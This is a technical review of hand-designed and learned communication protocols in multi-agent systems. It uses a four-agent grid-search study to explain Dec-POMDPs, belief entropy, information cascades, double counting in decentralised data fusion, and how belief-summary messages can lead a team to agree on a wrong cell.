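# Hand-designed and learned communication protocols in multi-agent systems: benchmarking, interpretability and hidden herding

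## What a communication protocol is and what is in dispute

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, programs or language models, that act in the same environment. Often no single agent can observe the whole environment, so the agents have to share what they find. A communication protocol is the set of rules for what an agent sends, when it sends it, and how a receiver uses it. People can design these rules by hand, or agents can learn them through training, in which they repeat a task many times and a learning algorithm adjusts their messages and actions so that the team earns more reward. For learned protocols, researchers have not settled how well they perform compared with hand-designed ones, how far people can interpret them, or whether they protect a team from agreeing on a wrong answer.

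*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) simulates a search by four agents, which start at the corners of a 50 × 50 grid and look for a target hidden in one of its 2,500 cells. Each agent observes the 25 cells around it and moves one cell per step. The team succeeds if enough agents (two, three or four, depending on the condition) reach the target within 200 steps. One agent can inspect at most about 1,000 cells in that time, or 40% of the grid, so the agents do badly if they all search the same region. An agent that finds the target needs to tell the others where it is. But an agent that has come to favour an empty cell can also communicate that location, and may lead the whole team to the wrong place.

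### The task in formal terms

The standard model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it as an extension of the single-agent case, in which one agent acts on incomplete information. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, 𝓗, γ⟩. For the grid search the symbols stand for the following:

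- I is the set of agents, here the four searchers.
- S is the set of states. A state says where the target lies and where each agent stands. An initial distribution b₀ makes every target cell equally likely.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: one step in any of four directions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the agents' joint action a turns state s into state s′. The agents move and the target stays put.
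- R(s, a) is a reward that the whole team shares, for instance 1 when enough agents have arrived and 0 otherwise.
- Oᵢ is the set of things agent i may observe, and O(a, s′, o) is the probability of the joint observation o after action a has led to s′. Detection in the grid search is perfect, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1.
- 𝓗 is the horizon, 200 steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a finite horizon γ can simply be 1.

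Each agent has a local history hᵢ, the list of its own past actions and observations, and a local policy πᵢ that maps this history to its next action, aᵢ = πᵢ(hᵢ). A joint policy is one local policy per agent. The goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. This is difficult because πᵢ can depend only on hᵢ, so an agent cannot use information that only a teammate has observed.

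That restriction makes the best joint policy hard to compute. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with two or more agents the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist for it, and exact methods will probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The environment picks two positions on a board and shows each agent only one of them, and each agent must name a tile without knowing the other position. The team can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if a consistent tiling of the whole board exists. In Amato's example, four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, have about 10 to the power of 23.5 million joint policies over ten steps. The best possible score for a task like the grid search is therefore not readily available.

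In this model, messages are extra actions for the sender and extra observations for the receiver, and any penalty for sending is subtracted from the reward. Amato explains that if the channel is instantaneous and noiseless and sending carries no penalty, the team problem reduces to a problem for one agent that sees everything the team sees. The agents can then do no better than share all their observations at every step, a protocol that a person can write in one line.

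In the grid search, an agent could send its complete observation in three bytes, because its own position takes 12 bits and 5 more are enough to report whether the target is in view and in which cell. The richest messages that Farr and colleagues tested take 35 bytes and carry beliefs instead of observations.

### Belief, entropy and disagreement

A belief is an agent's probability distribution over the possible states of the world. In the grid search it covers only the location of the target. Take a toy grid with four cells. Before any search the belief is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). If the agent inspects the first cell and finds it empty, the belief becomes (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). (The simulated agents of Farr and colleagues are a little softer: an empty look lowers the probability of a cell and does not set it to zero.)

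Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(c) log b(c),

where the sum runs over all cells c. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The uniform belief over four cells has entropy log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, the belief after one empty look has log 3 ≈ 1.10, and a belief that puts everything on one cell has 0. A lopsided belief such as (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) comes to about 0.94. Note that entropy measures confidence and says nothing about accuracy: an agent that is certain of the wrong cell also has an entropy of 0.

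Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two beliefs differ. It compares each of them with their average m = ½(b₁ + b₂):

JSD(b₁, b₂) = ½ KL(b₁‖m) + ½ KL(b₂‖m), with KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)).

The JSD does not depend on the order of the two beliefs, and it ranges from 0, for identical beliefs, to log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, for beliefs with no cell in common. Suppose there are two cells and two agents, with beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average belief is (0.5, 0.5) and the JSD is about 0.37 nats. If both agents believe (0.9, 0.1), the JSD is 0 whichever cell the target is in. It is also 0 if both agents have learned nothing and still hold the uniform belief. For a team, Farr and colleagues average the JSD over all pairs of agents. They measure accuracy separately, as the probability that the agents assign to the true cell.

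### Content, timing and fusion

Every communication protocol determines the content of a message, its timing, and its fusion, which is how the receiver combines the message with its own belief. Timing here includes who receives the message, since choosing recipients also determines whether a given link is open at a given step. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025) also groups the two, under the name "topology".

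Zhang and colleagues sort whole protocols into engineered, hybrid and learned ones. Labelling each part of a protocol "hand-designed" or "learned" is more exact, because many systems combine both kinds. The table labels the parts of the three communicating protocols in the grid search (C1, C2 and C3; C0 is silence) and of four systems from the reinforcement-learning literature that Amato describes.

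| Protocol | Content | Timing | Fusion or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Written: most probable cell, plus entropy | Written: every step | Written: raise the probability of that cell |
| C2 | Written: five most probable cells with their probabilities, plus entropy | Written: every step | Written: weight each sender by 1/entropy |
| C3 | As C2 | Written: only after entropy has changed by 0.20 nats | As C2 |
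| Subtask broadcasting | Written: the agent's current subtask | Written; learned in a later version | Learned |
| CommNet | Learned | Written: all agents broadcast | Averaging written, response learned |
| IC3Net | Learned | Learned | As CommNet |
| Variance Based Control | Learned | Written: a rule on action values | Message adjusts the receiver's action values |

A gate is the rule that determines whether an agent transmits at a given step. The gate in C3 compares the sender's current entropy with its entropy at its last transmission. An agent that starts from the uniform belief and rules out empty cells one by one must clear about 450 of the 2,500 cells before its entropy falls by 0.20 nats. When an agent finds the target, its entropy drops at once, so it transmits the discovery immediately.

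Subtask broadcasting, from work by Makar and colleagues in 2001, is an early hybrid in which people fixed the vocabulary and the agents learned how to respond to it. When later researchers added a penalty for sending, the agents also had to learn when to broadcast. In Variance Based Control, the agents learn the messages in training, but people designed the rule for exchanging them. An agent asks for messages only when its own two best actions are close in value, and teammates reply only if their message would affect that comparison. A person can therefore state exactly when a message will pass between two agents and still be unable to say what it means. Because the learned part varies, a finding about "learned protocols" needs a note of which part the agents learned.

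### From written languages to trained ones

Designers wrote the first agent languages entirely by hand, drawing on speech act theory, an idea from the philosophy of language that treats an utterance as an action such as requesting, committing or commanding. KQML, a language from the early 1990s, labelled each message with a speech act to show what the sender wanted done with the receiver's store of knowledge or goals. FIPA, a standards body that dates from 1996, later issued its own language, which never won the commercial support its backers had hoped for. In their survey *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) rate this classical approach as highly interpretable, because people had defined every meaning beforehand, but also as brittle and hard to scale.

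Researchers began applying deep reinforcement learning to communication in 2016, when Foerster and colleagues trained agents to choose messages along with actions. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, illustrate this approach with the signalling game. A sender observes an object and emits a string of symbols, which a receiver uses to pick out the object from several candidates. Both earn a reward if the choice is right. The symbols mean nothing at first, and any meaning they acquire comes from repeated trials and optimisation. Nobody writes a dictionary, so a researcher who wants one must reconstruct it from the agents' behaviour. Chen and colleagues rate the interpretability of such protocols as low to moderate.

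Language models already have a vocabulary from pretraining. Amato points out that in well-known systems such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, people still design the interaction protocol by hand and the agents do not learn from a reward. These systems are also hybrids, but unusual ones, because the words get their meaning from pretraining rather than from the protocol's designer or the task. More recent work trains language models on a shared team reward and treats a model's whole response as one action in a Dec-POMDP. Chen and colleagues rate the interpretability of language-model communication as high on the surface but uncertain at the level of control, which means that a person can understand the messages without knowing how much they affect what the agents do.

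### Three claims and two readings

Farr and colleagues tested only hand-designed protocols, and they defend that choice by comparing them with learned ones. They first claim that hand-designed protocols let a researcher isolate one property of communication and diagnose a failure. C2 and C3 support this claim because they have the same content and fusion rule, so any gap between them comes from the gate. A gap between C1 and C2 is harder to attribute to one property, since they differ in content, fusion and message size (7 bytes against 35).

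They next claim that learned protocols could serve as an upper bound on "achievable coordination efficiency", against which people could benchmark hand-designed ones. Strictly, an upper bound is a score that no protocol can beat. A learned protocol gives one only if training has come close to the best joint policy, and this task is too large for anyone to check that by computing the best joint policy exactly. The phrase also doesn't specify whether efficiency means the success rate, the time to success or the accuracy gained per byte, and one protocol may not be best on all three.

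Finally, Farr and colleagues argue that learned protocols trained to maximise task success would "likely suppress epistemic herding implicitly without revealing why". Epistemic herding is a convergence of the agents' beliefs caused by communication rather than new evidence. They label a failed episode malignant epistemic herding (MEH) if the average JSD between the agents was below 0.2 nats, about 29% of the maximum (the paper gives 14%, which appears to be an error). This label is broader than the concept of herding, because agents that shared every observation would hold nearly identical beliefs throughout, and all their failures would count as MEH even if they had used the evidence perfectly.

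Farr and colleagues did not train a learned protocol and leave that comparison to future work, so the claims about the upper bound and about herding are conjectures that no experiment in the paper supports.

The word "implicitly" can be read in two ways. It can mean that training makes herding rare, although nobody can identify the feature of the protocol that prevents it. Teams that lock onto a wrong cell lose reward, so the learning algorithm moves away from the messages that led them there. This is the natural sense of "suppress". It can also mean that herding survives training but goes unnoticed. The agents still lead each other to wrong answers, but their messages are vectors that no one can read, and the only reported result is a high success rate. For an operator, this hidden failure would be a much more serious problem than the missing explanation in the first case.

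Researchers cannot decide between these readings from success rates alone. A task like the grid search gives a failing team the same reward whether its agents agree or disagree, so training discourages herding only to the extent that herding lowers the success rate. A protocol can also raise the success rate even though the agents still agree in nearly all the remaining failures, and C2 did this in the grid search. To tell whether training has removed herding or hidden it, researchers have to examine what trained agents believe in the episodes they lose. Hand-written agents like those in the grid search store their beliefs as explicit probabilities, but trained agents usually store only neural network activations, from which researchers must first estimate the beliefs.

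## How sharing beliefs can produce agreement without evidence

A team can agree on a wrong answer even if every member reasons sensibly. In 1992, economists described one way this happens. People who see what others chose, but not why, soon have good reason to copy them and ignore their own information. Engineers who combine estimates from several sensors or robots know of another way. Agents send beliefs back and forth and count the same evidence again each time it returns.

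### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each also has a private signal, which is evidence for one restaurant that may be misleading. All signals are equally reliable. Suppose that 99 signals point to B, but the person whose signal points to A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can infer her signal from her choice. Her signal cancels his, so he relies on the 51% and also chooses A. He would have chosen A whatever his signal was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All hundred end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed his own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would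 everyone after her.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define a cascade as a situation in which an individual's action does not depend on that individual's private signal. Their basic model has two equally likely states of the world and a queue of agents who each name one of them. Every agent sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Each signal is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and an agent with no reason to prefer either answer tosses a coin. With p = 0.7 the model runs like this:

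- Agent 1 follows its signal.
- Agent 2 infers agent 1's signal from the choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel and it tosses a coin.
- Agent 3 copies the first two if they chose alike, even against its own signal. If they chose differently, their choices cancel, and agent 3 is in the position that agent 1 was in.

Agents 1 and 2 both choose correctly with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595, and both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases their choices differ and the process starts again with agents 3 and 4. A cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 0.247. The paper's general formula agrees. In a long queue, the probability of a correct cascade is

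p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)] = 1.19 / 1.58 ≈ 0.753.

So about a quarter of all groups settle on the wrong answer, and they do it quickly. The chance that ten agents choose without starting a cascade is 0.21⁵, or 0.04%.

An agent that relied on its own signal alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and watching any number of predecessors' choices lowers that error rate by only about five percentage points. If the agents could see each other's signals, a majority of 11 signals would be wrong about 8% of the time, and the error would approach zero as the group grew. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, shows that agents who see only choices always realise less than half of the possible gain from pooling signals. At p = 0.7, they realise about 18%.

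When the first two agents make matching choices, agent 3 is right to copy them even if its own signal disagrees. The matching choices make an answer 75.3% probable, and a contrary signal lowers that only to 56.7%. Every later agent makes the same calculation from the same two informative choices, so the agents in a cascade are not overconfident. Agreement based on so little evidence is fragile. If someone published a single contrary signal, the next agent with a contrary signal of its own would follow that signal instead of the group. A slightly better-informed leader makes the group less accurate. If agent 1's signal is 71% accurate and everyone knows it, agent 2 defers instead of tossing a coin, everyone else follows, and the group is right only 71% of the time.

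Cascades form because a choice between two options reveals little about the evidence behind it. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if agents can choose from a continuous range, and small adjustments affect their payoff, each choice usually reveals the agent's signal and no cascade starts. An agent that transmits only its favourite answer likewise reveals little about its evidence. A probability is more informative because the receiver can infer the sender's evidence from it, but only if the receiver knows what the sender had already heard from others.

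### Double counting

Receivers often don't know that. The effect is easiest to follow in log-odds, L = log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability an agent gives to one of two answers, because independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds. If the two answers start equally likely, one signal of accuracy 0.7 in favor of that answer raises L from 0 to log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.847.

Suppose two agents each hold one such signal, and both signals point to the same answer. Each agent sends its log-odds, and the other adds them to its own. Both now have log-odds of 1.695, a probability of 0.845. This is correct, because two signals of accuracy 0.7 that agree are both right with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. Then they exchange messages again. Each sends 1.695, and the other adds it as if it were new evidence. Their log-odds rise to 3.389, a probability of 0.967, and after a third exchange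 to 6.778, a probability of 0.999, though neither agent has observed anything since the start. After n exchanges, the agents treat their two signals as 2ⁿ signals.

The arithmetic is the same when both signals are wrong, which happens 9% of the time, so the agents give the wrong answer a probability of 0.999. When the two signals agree, they are wrong about one time in six, but a confidence of 0.999 implies an error about one time in 900.

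New evidence then does little to correct the misled agents. If one of them observes a correct signal, its confidence in the wrong answer falls only from 0.999 to 0.997. It would need eight correct signals to get back to even odds, whereas an agent that had counted the evidence properly would need two. Agreement built on double counting also becomes harder to overturn with every exchange, unlike a cascade, which stays as weak as the evidence that started it.

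In that example, repetition inflates the agents' confidence but does not change which answer they prefer. In a larger network, it can also overturn a majority. Suppose six outer agents exchange messages only with a seventh agent, the hub. Four of the outer agents hold a correct signal, while the hub and the other two hold a wrong one. An observer who counted each signal once would assign the correct answer a probability of 0.70. The table shows the agents' log-odds as they add up whatever log-odds they receive. The unit is one signal, and positive numbers favour the correct answer.

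| Agent | Start | 1st exchange | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub (wrong signal) | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | −17 |
| Each of four outer agents (correct signal) | +1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| Each of two outer agents (wrong signal) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −4 | −5 |

From the third exchange on, all seven agents prefer the wrong answer. The hub sends its signal to six agents at once and each of them sends it back, so it is counted in the sums more often than any other signal.

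Engineers also call this problem rumour propagation. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a key challenge in decentralised data fusion.

### Herding, overconfidence and justified consensus

Comparing the agents' beliefs with a pooled belief helps distinguish herding from legitimate agreement. The pooled belief is the one an observer would hold after seeing all the team's observations and counting each once. In the two-agent example, it is 0.845. A team that stops there has reached a justified consensus, although it will be wrong in 15.5% of such cases. If the team goes on to 0.999, it has gone beyond its evidence, even when its answer is right. Whether the shared answer is right therefore does not establish whether the team herded.

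The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't capture this distinction either, because it is zero at every step of the two-agent example. The two agents agree from the start, so communication gives them unwarranted confidence rather than making them converge. In the seven-agent network, the beliefs do converge, from a four-to-three split to unanimity for the minority's answer.

An individual can be overconfident without communicating, for instance by treating a signal with accuracy 0.7 as if it were 0.9. Farr and colleagues distinguish this individual fault from malignant epistemic herding, which they regard as a failure of the team. The cascade model supports the distinction, because in that model a little individual overconfidence helps the group. If agent 2 slightly overrates its own signal, it always follows that signal instead of ever tossing a coin, so the first two choices reveal two signals.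 Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this improves decisions on average from agent 3 onwards. At p = 0.7, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 24.7% to 19.4%.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to send observations and let each receiver work out its own belief. Each observation carries a tag that states who made it and when, so a receiver can discard any that it already has. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the sets of observations that two agents hold, and b₀ is the belief they both started from, the fused belief about the state θ is

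b(θ) ∝ b₀(θ) × the product of p(z | θ) over all z in Z₁ ∪ Z₂,

where p(z | θ) is the probability of observation z if the state is θ. The union Z₁ ∪ Z₂ contains each observation once, so the two agents reach 0.845 and stay there however often they talk. The cost is mainly bandwidth and memory. Agents without a direct link must relay each other's observations, and everyone has to store the tags. Receivers also need to know how reliable the sender's sensor is. In the grid search this remedy would be cheap, because an observation takes far fewer bytes than a belief summary. For robots that observe the world through cameras it could be very expensive.

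Agents can also exchange beliefs and subtract what they already share. Dagan and Ahmed (2021), in *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion*, give the exact rule:

p_f(θ) ∝ p₁(θ) p₂(θ) / p_c(θ).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agents' beliefs, and p_c is the belief implied by their common information. In log-odds the rule is L_f = L₁ + L₂ − L_c. At the first exchange the agents have no information in common, so L_c is 0 and they reach 1.695 as before. At the second exchange all their information is common, so the result is 1.695 + 1.695 − 1.695 = 1.695. p_c should also include the shared starting belief, because otherwise the agents would count it twice.

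It is hard to determine p_c. A channel filter records, for each link, the information that has already passed over it. This works if the network is a tree, with only one path between any two agents. In a network with loops, agent 1 may tell agent 2, which tells agent 3, which tells agent 1, and the record for the link between 3 and 1 does not show that agent 1 was the source. The four searchers in the grid all broadcast to each other, so their network contains many such loops. The alternative is to keep a pedigree of all the information that has gone into each fusion. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) describes this as cumbersome and impractical in large networks whose links form ad hoc. The messages are also large, since a complete belief over 2,500 cells takes about 10,000 bytes at four bytes per probability.

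Julier and Uhlmann's covariance intersection, from 1997, does without the record. It applies to estimates that consist of a mean x and a covariance matrix P, which describes the uncertainty of the estimate in each direction. The inverse, P⁻¹, measures how much information the estimate contains. The fused estimate is a weighted average of the information:

P_f⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

P_f⁻¹ x_f = ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂

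The receiver chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that minimizes the fused uncertainty, measured by the trace or determinant of P_f. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) rewrites the average as the sum of both agents' information minus a common part, which covariance intersection estimates as (1 − ω) times the first agent's information plus ω times the second's. Covariance intersection therefore also subtracts shared information, but it uses a cautious estimate of what the agents share instead of a record of it.

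Suppose two robots estimate the position of an object along a line, each with a variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the correct fused variance is 2. Covariance intersection returns 4, however it weights the two estimates, so the robots gain nothing by sharing them. It can do better in two dimensions. If one robot has variances of 1 east-west and 9 north-south, and the other has the reverse, equal weights give a variance of 1.8 in both directions. If the errors were independent, the correct value would be 0.9. Engineers call such a result conservative, meaning that it never understates the uncertainty. Funk and colleagues point out that covariance intersection often overstates the uncertainty, and they obtain tighter estimates by using several weights and whatever is known about which errors are independent. Farr and colleagues modelled their inverse-entropy weights on covariance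 intersection, but they acknowledge that its guarantees do not extend to beliefs over grid cells.

Logarithmic pooling applies the same idea to any probability distribution:

p_f(θ) ∝ p₁(θ)^ω × p₂(θ)^(1−ω).

With more agents, each belief gets its own exponent, and the exponents must sum to one to prevent double counting. If two agents hold the same belief p, the pool returns p^ω × p^(1−ω) = p, however often they repeat the exchange. If the exponents summed to two, it would return p², which is the error in the two-agent example. In log-odds, the rule is a weighted average, L_f = ωL₁ + (1 − ω)L₂.

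Pooling this way loses information. Two agents whose independent signals agree both stay at 0.70, although their combined evidence supports 0.845. With equal weights, an agent that has reached 0.93 after three agreeing signals drops to 0.78 when it pools with an agent that has seen none. *Decentralized Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Filtering for Vehicle Tracking* (2019) describes this family of methods as never overconfident and therefore sub-optimal. If the first two agents' signals were both wrong, the agents are still wrong after pooling, but at 0.70 each needs only one correct signal to return to even odds.

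### Whether a group should communicate less

All these remedies take the agents' observations as given. In many tasks, however, an agent's belief also determines what it observes next, so a group can go wrong even if it shares raw evidence and counts every item once. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 simulation study, illustrates this with four medical researchers and a new treatment. Further work on the old treatment reveals nothing about which of the two is better. The researchers believe that the new one is better with probabilities 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment that seems better to them, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose that the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. After everyone has shared their results, the four probabilities are 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tests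 the new treatment again and the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of such misleading results is 16% in this example. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another test.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each network. Groups in a complete network, where everyone saw everyone's results, learned fastest. Groups in a circle, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, took longer but found the better treatment more often. Among groups of six, four of the five most reliable networks would split in two if they lost any one link. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

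This finding, which other researchers call the Zollman effect, does not contradict the principle that a team with a free and perfect channel can do no better than share all its observations. That principle is about the best joint policy, which would keep somebody testing the new treatment for the sake of the group. The researchers in Zollman's model always choose what currently looks best, and some keep experimenting only because they lack information. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, gets the same benefit by giving researchers more extreme initial beliefs. When he combines extreme beliefs with limited information, the diversity never ends and the group fails to converge. Sparse networks are therefore one of several ways to delay agreement. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective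 Problem Solving*, argue that many other aids to group problem-solving, such as individual inertia and noisy transmission, work for the same reason.

The effect is also much narrower than it first appeared. Zollman had set the success rates of the two treatments at 0.5 and 0.501 and reported that the ranking of the networks held for other values too. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model over a wider range, with at least 10,000 runs per setting. For ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment's success rate was 0.51, and it vanished at 0.525 and above. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle found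 it in every run but took 1,977 rounds. Limiting communication helped only if the group was small, its samples were small and the options were nearly equal, and otherwise just slowed the group down.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in Zollman's own model, so sparse networks were slower there but did no other harm. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes try the option they think is worse, and fully connected groups do better once agents do this often enough. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore recommend more stubborn or more exploratory agents over less communication, since withholding data from a group that already has too little makes little sense. Experiments with people have not settled whether less communication helps. Rosenstock and colleagues cite one in which less connected groups did better on harder searches, but *Copy or collaborate?*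 (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) still describes the research on networks and complex problems as contradictory.

The grid search resembles Zollman's model in that the team is small and each agent heads for the cell that currently looks best. The difference is that a mistaken agent keeps learning, because when it reaches an empty cell it sees that the target is not there and lowers its belief in that cell. The team can therefore recover from a wrong consensus if it has time. But crossing the grid from one corner to the opposite one takes 98 of the 200 steps, and messages from teammates that have not yet seen the empty cell can raise that cell's probability again.

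## What hand-designed protocols reveal when one property is varied at a time

In their grid search, Farr and colleagues vary only how the agents communicate. Under every protocol, the agents move greedily toward the cell they currently consider most probable. Farr and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the best way to search, but because all the protocols share it, any systematic difference in their results must come from the messages.

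The experiment crosses four protocols with three levels of packet loss, three delivery delays (0, 1 or 3 steps) and three requirements for success (two, three or four agents at the target). Farr and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes in each of the 108 conditions. Their main results come from a network that delivers every message without delay.

### Four protocols and their scores

Under C0 the agents stay silent, and under C1 they send their best guess at every step. Under C2 they send a summary of their five most probable cells at every step. Under C3 they send the same summary only after their entropy has changed by 0.20 nats, a rule Farr and colleagues call entropy-delta gating.

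An agent that receives such summaries updates its belief by the rule

b′(c) ∝ b(c) + Σⱼ wⱼ mⱼ(c).

Here b(c) is the receiver's own probability for cell c, and mⱼ(c) is the probability that sender j reported for it, or zero if c was not among the sender's five cells. The sign ∝ means that the receiver rescales the results to sum to one. The weight wⱼ is proportional to 1/Hⱼ, where Hⱼ is the sender's entropy, so confident senders count for more. An agent that has just found the target has an entropy near zero, and its message outweighs all others. The weights hardly differ among agents that are still searching. Ruling out 1,000 of the 2,500 cells lowers an agent's entropy from 7.82 to 7.31 nats, which raises its weight by only 7%.

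The table gives the results when two agents must reach the target. The second-to-last column is the share of failed episodes that meet the definition of malignant epistemic herding (MEH).

| Protocol | Success rate | Steps to success | Mean belief in the true cell | MEH, share of failures | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0: silence | 0.404 | 121.3 | 0.303 | – | 0 |
| C1: best guess | 0.388 | 82.1 | 0.345 | 0.963 | 1,856 |
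| C2: five cells, every step | 0.639 | 86.4 | 0.633 | 0.990 | 1,537 |
| C3: five cells, gated | 0.734 | 93.7 | 0.700 | 0.062 | 19 |

C3 has the highest success rate and sends about 1% as many messages as C2. The counts for C1 and C2 work out at twelve messages per step, one for each pair of sender and recipient, so a single broadcast counts as three messages. C3's 19 messages therefore amount to only about six broadcasts by the whole team in an episode.

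The average times cover successful episodes only. A protocol that succeeds only when the target is easy to find will have a short average time, so C1's shortest average does not show that it would be quicker than the others on the same targets.

### Why best guesses did not beat silence

Farr and colleagues write that all three communicating protocols improve on silence in both success and belief in the true cell. Their table contradicts this for C1's success rate, which is 38.8% against 40.4% for silence. With 1,000 episodes each, this gap is well within chance, which suggests that best-guess messages made no difference when two agents had to arrive. They made a large difference when more agents were needed. With three agents required, C1 succeeds in 38.8% of episodes and silence in 11.7%; with four, the figures are 38.5% and 1.6%.

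C1's success rate barely moves as the requirement rises, so its teams arrive together or not at all. The silent teams behave like four separate searchers, and their results can be used to estimate how often at least one agent finds the target, which Farr and colleagues do not report. A silent agent that has not found the target gives the true cell almost no probability, so the mean belief in the true cell is roughly the share of agents that have found it. When all four must arrive, episodes nearly always run to the end, and that share is 0.336. If each agent found the target independently with this probability, two or more would do so in 41% of episodes, three or more in 11%, and all four in 1.3%. These figures are close to the observed success rates. By the same calculation, at least one agent finds the target in about 81% of episodes.

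A C1 team needs only one agent to find the target early enough for the others to reach it, yet it succeeds in 39% of episodes. Some discoveries would come too late, but C3 teams succeed in 73% of episodes, so lateness can explain only a small part of the gap. Constantly sharing best guesses helps gather the team after a discovery, but it seems to have roughly halved the chance that anyone finds the target at all, presumably because agents that head for the same cell stop searching separate parts of the grid.

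The runs with packet loss support this explanation. In the simulated network, messages collide more often when more agents transmit. If n agents send at once, each message is lost with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the base rate. With four senders, 34% of messages are lost at a base rate of 10%, and 76% at a base rate of 30%. Without delay, C1's success rate for two agents was 36.1% with no packet loss, 42.7% at the 10% base rate and 39.9% at the 30% base rate. The success rates for three and four agents follow the same pattern, so teams did better when the network randomly dropped some of the agents' best guesses.

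C2 does much better than C1, and Farr and colleagues attribute this to richer content. That is plausible, but C2's messages are also five times as long. They suggest that their efficiency measure, the final belief in the true cell divided by the bytes sent, accounts for this difference, but it does not do so very well. C1 scores 26.6 (in millionths) and C2 only 11.8, although C2 succeeds far more often. C3 scores 1,091, about 92 times as much as C2, nearly all because it sends 81 times fewer messages, since its mean belief in the true cell is only 11% higher. Farr and colleagues acknowledge that a fully controlled comparison would equalise the bytes. One way to do this would be to let C1 agents send their best guess at every step and C2 agents send five cells at every fifth step.

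### How five cells can take over a belief

Farr and colleagues attribute C2's failures to a feedback loop. An agent confident in a wrong cell broadcasts with a high weight and pulls its teammates towards that cell. As their entropy falls, their own messages gain weight and reinforce the wrong belief. This resembles double counting, but it does not explain how the first agent became confident in a wrong cell.

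A confident belief in a wrong cell can arise only in the fusion step, not from an agent's own observations. The sensors in the grid search are perfect, so an agent never sees a target that is not there. When it sees no target, it shifts probability from the cells in view to the rest. An agent searching alone would therefore hold a nearly even belief over all the cells it had not inspected. Even after finding 1,000 cells empty, it would give each of the remaining 1,500 a probability of less than 0.1%.

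A calculation that Farr and colleagues do not make shows how. It needs only their rule and the assumption that the receiver scales the weights of incoming messages to sum to one. Suppose nobody has learned anything, so every agent gives each of the 2,500 cells a probability of 1/2,500, and all agents happen to name the same five cells. The receiver adds the reported 1/2,500 to its own 1/2,500 for each of those cells, which gives 2/2,500, and adds nothing for the other 2,495. The odds that the target is in one of the five cells were 5 to 2,495, or 1 to 499, and are now 2 to 499.

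The odds double every round, so after n rounds they are 2ⁿ to 499. The five cells hold 0.2% of the belief at the start, 1.6% after three rounds, 11% after six, 51% after nine and 89% after twelve. No agent has observed anything, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) has been zero throughout.

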